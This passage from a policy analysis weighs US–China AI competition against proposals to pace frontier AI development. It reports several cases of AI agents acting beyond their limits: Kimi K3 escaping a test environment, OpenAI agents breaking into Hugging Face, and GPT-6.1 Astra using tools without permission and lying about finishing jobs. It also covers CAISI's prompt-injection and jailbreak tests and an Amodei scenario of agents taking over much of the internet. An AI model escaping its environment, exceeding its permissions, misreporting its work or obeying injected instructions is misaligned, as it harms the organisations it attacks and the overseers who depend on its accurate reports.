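The index favors companies that publish a lot, in the style of Western corporate governance. The institute itself warned in the July 2025 edition that voluntary disclosure is less common in China and that Chinese developers rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them. Experts can credit a published framework but not test results sent only to the CAC. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it has an interest in low grades but no obvious reason to favor American companies.

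CAISI, the US federal testing body, studies the models instead of the companies. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one experiment, the testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

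These differences are large and match DeepSeek's own admission about jailbreaks. But CAISI is not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its job under the *AI Action Plan* includes looking for Communist Party influence in Chinese models. Its comparison with DeepSeek also covered politics and market share, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant. The jailbreak figures are more trustworthy than the overall conclusion, because anyone with the weights can repeat that test.

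CAISI has also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi models, mainly for their capabilities. In late 2025 it compared Kimi K2 Thinking's abilities with those of American models and measured its censorship. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. A high score in such a test means that a model could do more damage, but doesn't show how careful Moonshot was. Kimi K3's escape from a test environment doesn't distinguish Moonshot from American developers either, since American models had done much the same that summer.

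None of these comparisons shows why a company made its choices. A weak defense against jailbreaks could result from haste to catch up with OpenAI, a price war with Alibaba, a shortage of staff or chips, or a regulator that tests for other things.

### Investors, staff and customers

OpenAI's investors were comparing it with Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's main commercial rival is Anthropic, another San Francisco company.

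OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice. That counts against the simplest argument about competition, that a company that is behind always cuts safety. OpenAI may have expected another serious incident to hurt it more than the delay would, since a model that attacks outsiders can frighten customers and lead to new laws.

Stock market listings could strengthen either kind of pressure. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai lost more than 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about 190 million, so its shareholders need rapid growth. A listed company also has to tell investors about serious risks, and its share price may fall after an accident. But investors can't see most safety work, and a cut in testing might never appear in the accounts.

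Staff probably had more influence on the cancelled release than investors did. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company had already faced resignations and public warnings from former employees by early September, according to Siddiqui. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a competitor will usually hire them. In the United States, competition between developers therefore helps safety, because a company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a more careful one. Chinese researchers have less of this leverage abroad because Beijing restricts some of their travel.

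The faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also mattered to customers. A business can't rely on an agent that uses tools without permission or lies about whether it finished a job, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults even if no one had been worried about loss of control. A model that was honest and obedient but too helpful to someone building a weapon would be a harder test of the company's priorities, because most customers would never notice the problem.

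Lawsuits have mostly changed consumer products. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and within about a week the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. Character.AI restricted chats for minors while facing similar lawsuits. None of the six decisions in the table followed a lawsuit.

For Chinese developers, chips are a more immediate constraint than any of these. Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases if it has no overseas computing. That would leave it more time for testing but fewer chips to test with, and each release would matter more to its finances.

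### Price competition from China

Chinese companies put the most pressure on American developers through cheap open-weight models. The price war began in China in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model at a very low price. Alibaba soon cut the price of one of its own models by 97 percent, and foreign customers later benefited from the same competition. A company can run an open model on its own servers without paying the developer, so a closed developer has to offer something noticeably better or charge less.

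OpenAI's decision to publish weights again is the best evidence for claim 3. The company had released no open-weight language model since 2019, partly because of concerns about misuse. In August 2025 it released two, called gpt-oss, a step that no one can reverse. Altman told CNBC that without these models the world would mostly build on Chinese open models, and that this "was a factor in our decision, for sure".

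In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests. It also trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" level of risk. So Chinese competition influenced whether OpenAI published a model, but it apparently did not stop the company from testing it first. Altman also had a reason to emphasize China, since the Trump administration had just called for more American open models.

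Price competition could affect safety less visibly. If monitoring uses a fifth as much computing as the work it checks, a developer that leaves it out can charge less. Customers who run an open model themselves can skip such checks. A closed developer with shrinking profits might then try to save money on monitoring or on the filters that screen users' requests. None of the six decisions is an example of this, but a company would be unlikely to announce such a cut.

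The American company Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Amazon promotes the model as an alternative to Chinese ones. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

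Ergo may win some customers who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model, but it also gives Anthropic and OpenAI another low-priced American competitor. Even if the US government blocked every Chinese model, both companies would still have to compete with Amazon on price.

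## Can one country slow its developers without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow its frontier developers modestly and stay ahead of China, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. That advantage depends on chip export controls, which Washington loosened and then tightened again in 2026. Claim 4 of the race framing, that stricter rules at home hand the lead to the other side, is therefore more convincing for a long halt than for safety tests or a short wait. An agreement with China would make slowing down less risky, but the two governments have agreed on almost nothing that would slow developers.

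### What Johnson and Bessent argued

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on September 15, 2026, that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

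The case against slowing American developers depends on four assumptions: slowing down would shrink the American lead, China would continue at full speed, losing the lead would be disastrous, and AI companies can handle the dangers themselves.

For now, China would carry on if the United States slowed its developers. Its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggests in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the ministry's position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

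In his warning, Bessent treats AI as a contest that one side wins for good. Graylin doubts this, because rivals can copy AI systems and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today.

The assumption that companies can choose to slow down fits badly with the rest of the argument. If slowing down loses the lead to China, it does so whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. Yet Johnson said developers "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC that "they can slow down any time they want to" and that the government would not give them a "liability shield".

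Johnson rejected a moratorium, but he supports some rules despite his warning about China. He said that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose call for pacing started that week's argument, doesn't want a moratorium either.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

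Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models show how AI can deceive people or pursue a task recklessly, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan had three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this plan into principles for an American law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI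 first. He also wants to keep the chip export controls. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent that morning, which suggests that investors didn't see the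 delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### What would a wait cost?

A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build its own successor. A 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26, far more than any developer manages now, so it will have little effect unless progress becomes much faster.

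The developer loses less time than the wait lasts, because its staff can keep working with the older model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the developer does work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the developer loses 60 days. The developer therefore loses the most time when AI has become very good at research, which is also when Amodei considers unchecked progress most dangerous.

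The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so even losing 30 days is serious. Three such losses could erase the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Similarly, in the race model with a safety floor, the leader stayed ahead under a moderate domestic floor but not under a high one.

If the United States slowed its developers, Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn from American models. According to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies distill closed American models. If he is right, slower American progress would give them less to copy. The newsletter article *America First* calls it very plausible that coordinated pacing in the United States would also slow open models from the rest of the world. Nobody has a reliable estimate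 of how much Chinese progress comes from copying, so it would be unwise to count on this effect.

### Can computing power pay for caution?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American lead is several years of computing power, not a few months of research. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean limiting what developers spend on research while they continue to sell AI to customers.

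The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of about ten to one and says the advantage is growing. The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack puts one leading American lab's computing power at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, if both have equally capable AI. Research speeds up less than computing power grows because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

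These two numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The same rule shows what the American lab could give up:

| Computing the US lab spends on research, compared with the Chinese lab | Share of the US lab's computing | Research speed, compared with the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times as much | 100% | About 1.9 times |
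| Twice as much | 57% | About 1.4 times |
| The same | 29% | The same |

In the middle row, the American lab could spend 43 percent of its computing on safety and security and still pull further ahead. In the bottom row, it would keep its existing lead while using less than a third of its computing for research.

Parrack adds that computing power is valuable even if the two countries' models are equally good, because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run. With nine times China's computing power, the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. That figure assumes that American labs together use as much for research as China does. If four labs each used that much,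 the United States would still have 14 times as much left.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports the point about running models but weakens the point about research. It argues that a country with less computing power can still train competitive models, because even American companies trained their frontier models with only a fraction of their computing power. China's disadvantage is instead in using AI widely and trying many approaches at once.

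Recent history also fits poorly with the estimate of 1.9. American developers have had far more computing power for years, yet China's lag has shrunk to a few months. Parrack would presumably reply that computing power speeds up research more now that AI does some of the research. This is reasonable, but it means the estimate describes an advantage that has barely begun to show in the models.

Pacing could also save time. Parrack points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months through forced pauses, failed training runs and a canceled release, and had to notify more than 100 organizations about its agents' behavior. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. It would also give American labs time to protect their model weights from spies, since China could erase a research lead overnight by stealing them.

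### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack raises three objections: China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

China could threaten a single American lab's lead by combining all its AI computing in one national project. If China's leading lab has less than 29 percent of the country's AI computing, the project would have more than the leading American lab. The United States as a whole would still have nine times as much as the project, but divided among several competing companies. However, outsiders would probably notice such a project, and American developers could then speed up again, so the nine-to-one advantage is a fairly good answer to this objection.

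This doesn't answer the objection about export controls, because the American lab's advantage depends on those controls. If China doubled its computing power relative to the United States, that advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the American lab's research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The lab could then slow down much less for safety without losing its lead. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that chip controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between. A government that wants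 its developers to slow down therefore needs stricter chip controls than one that lets them race.

An accidental loss of the lead would be easier to repair if officials noticed it early. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, an American lab three months behind would need a little over three months at full speed to catch up. But that ratio assumes both sides have equally capable AI, and the side in front would have better AI to help with its research. Estimates of the gap also differ by two or three months, so China could be ahead before American officials agreed that it was.

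### Does dropping rules buy security?

Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules wouldn't make a country more secure even if AI development were a race, mainly because an AI lead doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safety rules to get ahead could lose its lead within months and still be without the rules.

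Short leads are also a reason to hurry. If rivals can catch up in months, they can also overtake, and a government that believes the leader gains something decisive will not want to wait. Abiri's point about durability holds only if a small, brief lead is worth little.

Abiri's evidence that rules don't hold back innovation comes largely from environmental law. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that repay the cost of complying. A later research review that Abiri cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. These findings make it plausible that audits, incident reports and safety frameworks cost developers little. They don't support the same conclusion about Amodei's speed limit, whose whole purpose is to slow developers down.

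Abiri's best argument is about what happens to security when the rules go. He divides the dangers into three periods:

- In the near term, weaker rules leave cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation free to spread.
- In the medium term, AI could guide small groups through making biological weapons. Governments would need measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous knowledge.
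- In the long term, countries in a hurry could deploy AGI that nobody can control.

A country that removes its safeguards also endangers itself. A terrorist could use an American model against Americans, and an escaped model would be just as dangerous if it came from the leading country. Johnson and Bessent could answer that a superior Chinese military AI would be worse. Neither Abiri nor the two politicians can quantify these dangers, but Abiri is right that the case against regulation usually counts only the danger of falling behind.

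### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Bessent also led the American approach to China. Before talks that September, the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China*). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The details were evidently unfinished, because in early October Washington was still planning to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

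Such a channel would be useful if an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, as models did with several companies' networks that summer. Without a warning, Beijing might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the channel's rules would not limit how fast a developer could train its next model.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released afterwards contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's report on the talks (November 2026). Without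 a written record, either government could later deny the agreement or interpret it differently.

A pacing agreement would demand far more, because each side would have to know how fast the other was training new models. Singer calls the science of checking such promises "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to do so. It isn't yet clear which checks are technically possible, or whether either country would let the other's inspectors near its data centers. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares the task to arms control.

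### Would China accept second place?

Chinese experts quoted in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, say that pacing is a way to contain China. They argue that Amodei and Johnson both want to preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecom expert.

The charge is partly fair. Amodei says openly that the United States should not lose its lead by pacing, and in the same essay he urges tighter chip controls and action against distillation. A Chinese official who read it would see a plan in which both countries slow down and China stays behind. But Ma was wrong to predict that no company would slow down, since OpenAI had already paused some training that summer and did so again nine days after the article appeared.

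In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never sign a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and use that threat to get a deal in which both sides slow down. On this view, Washington would have to offer Beijing something in return for slowing down.

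This conflicts with Amodei's plan, which seeks an agreement while keeping export controls in place. If the controls are what Washington has to trade, it can't keep all of them and still expect a deal. Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that safety talks are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its advantage in computing power. In both views, American strength gets China to negotiate, but they differ on what Washington should offer. A threat also carries a risk, because earlier chip controls made Beijing put far more effort into its own chips.

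### How would companies measure a limit?

An agreement among American companies would be easier to reach than one with China and could come first. Anton Leicht, who wrote the Carnegie article with Singer, says the industry needs a standard for what counts as paced development. The standard might be based on what models can do, how developers use their computing power, or how they divide resources between old models and new ones.

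On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

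Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and no one has to write new tests as models improve.

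Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Models learn to predict text mainly in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more powerful.

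Every proposed limit leaves developers some way around it:

| Limit | What it restricts | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Release many small improvements, none of them "much stronger" |
| Parrack's cap on research | Computing power spent on research | Record research as work for customers |
| OpenAI's capability limits | How far a model may exceed people, perhaps measured by perplexity | Add reinforcement learning |

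Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could catch most of these tricks, so Amodei put these evaluators first in his plan. The wait looks like the easiest of the three limits for them to check, since they can see in a company's records when its staff began using a model.

### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

American competition law bans agreements between rivals that restrain trade, such as promises to produce less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. The subscribers have an interest in the case because a slower industry would give them worse models for their money.

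The lawsuit may well fail. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to do anything, and a company that delays a model on its own is not part of a cartel. But a binding promise to train more slowly would be much closer to what the law forbids, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss the subject, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

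The legal risk undermines the claim that companies can slow down whenever they like. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its American rivals, but if it agrees with those rivals to slow down together, they may face a lawsuit. Leicht adds that the president might be able to use competition law to stop companies from coordinating. Congress could remove much of this difficulty by requiring every frontier developer to observe the same waiting period, since the companies would then not need an agreement with one another.
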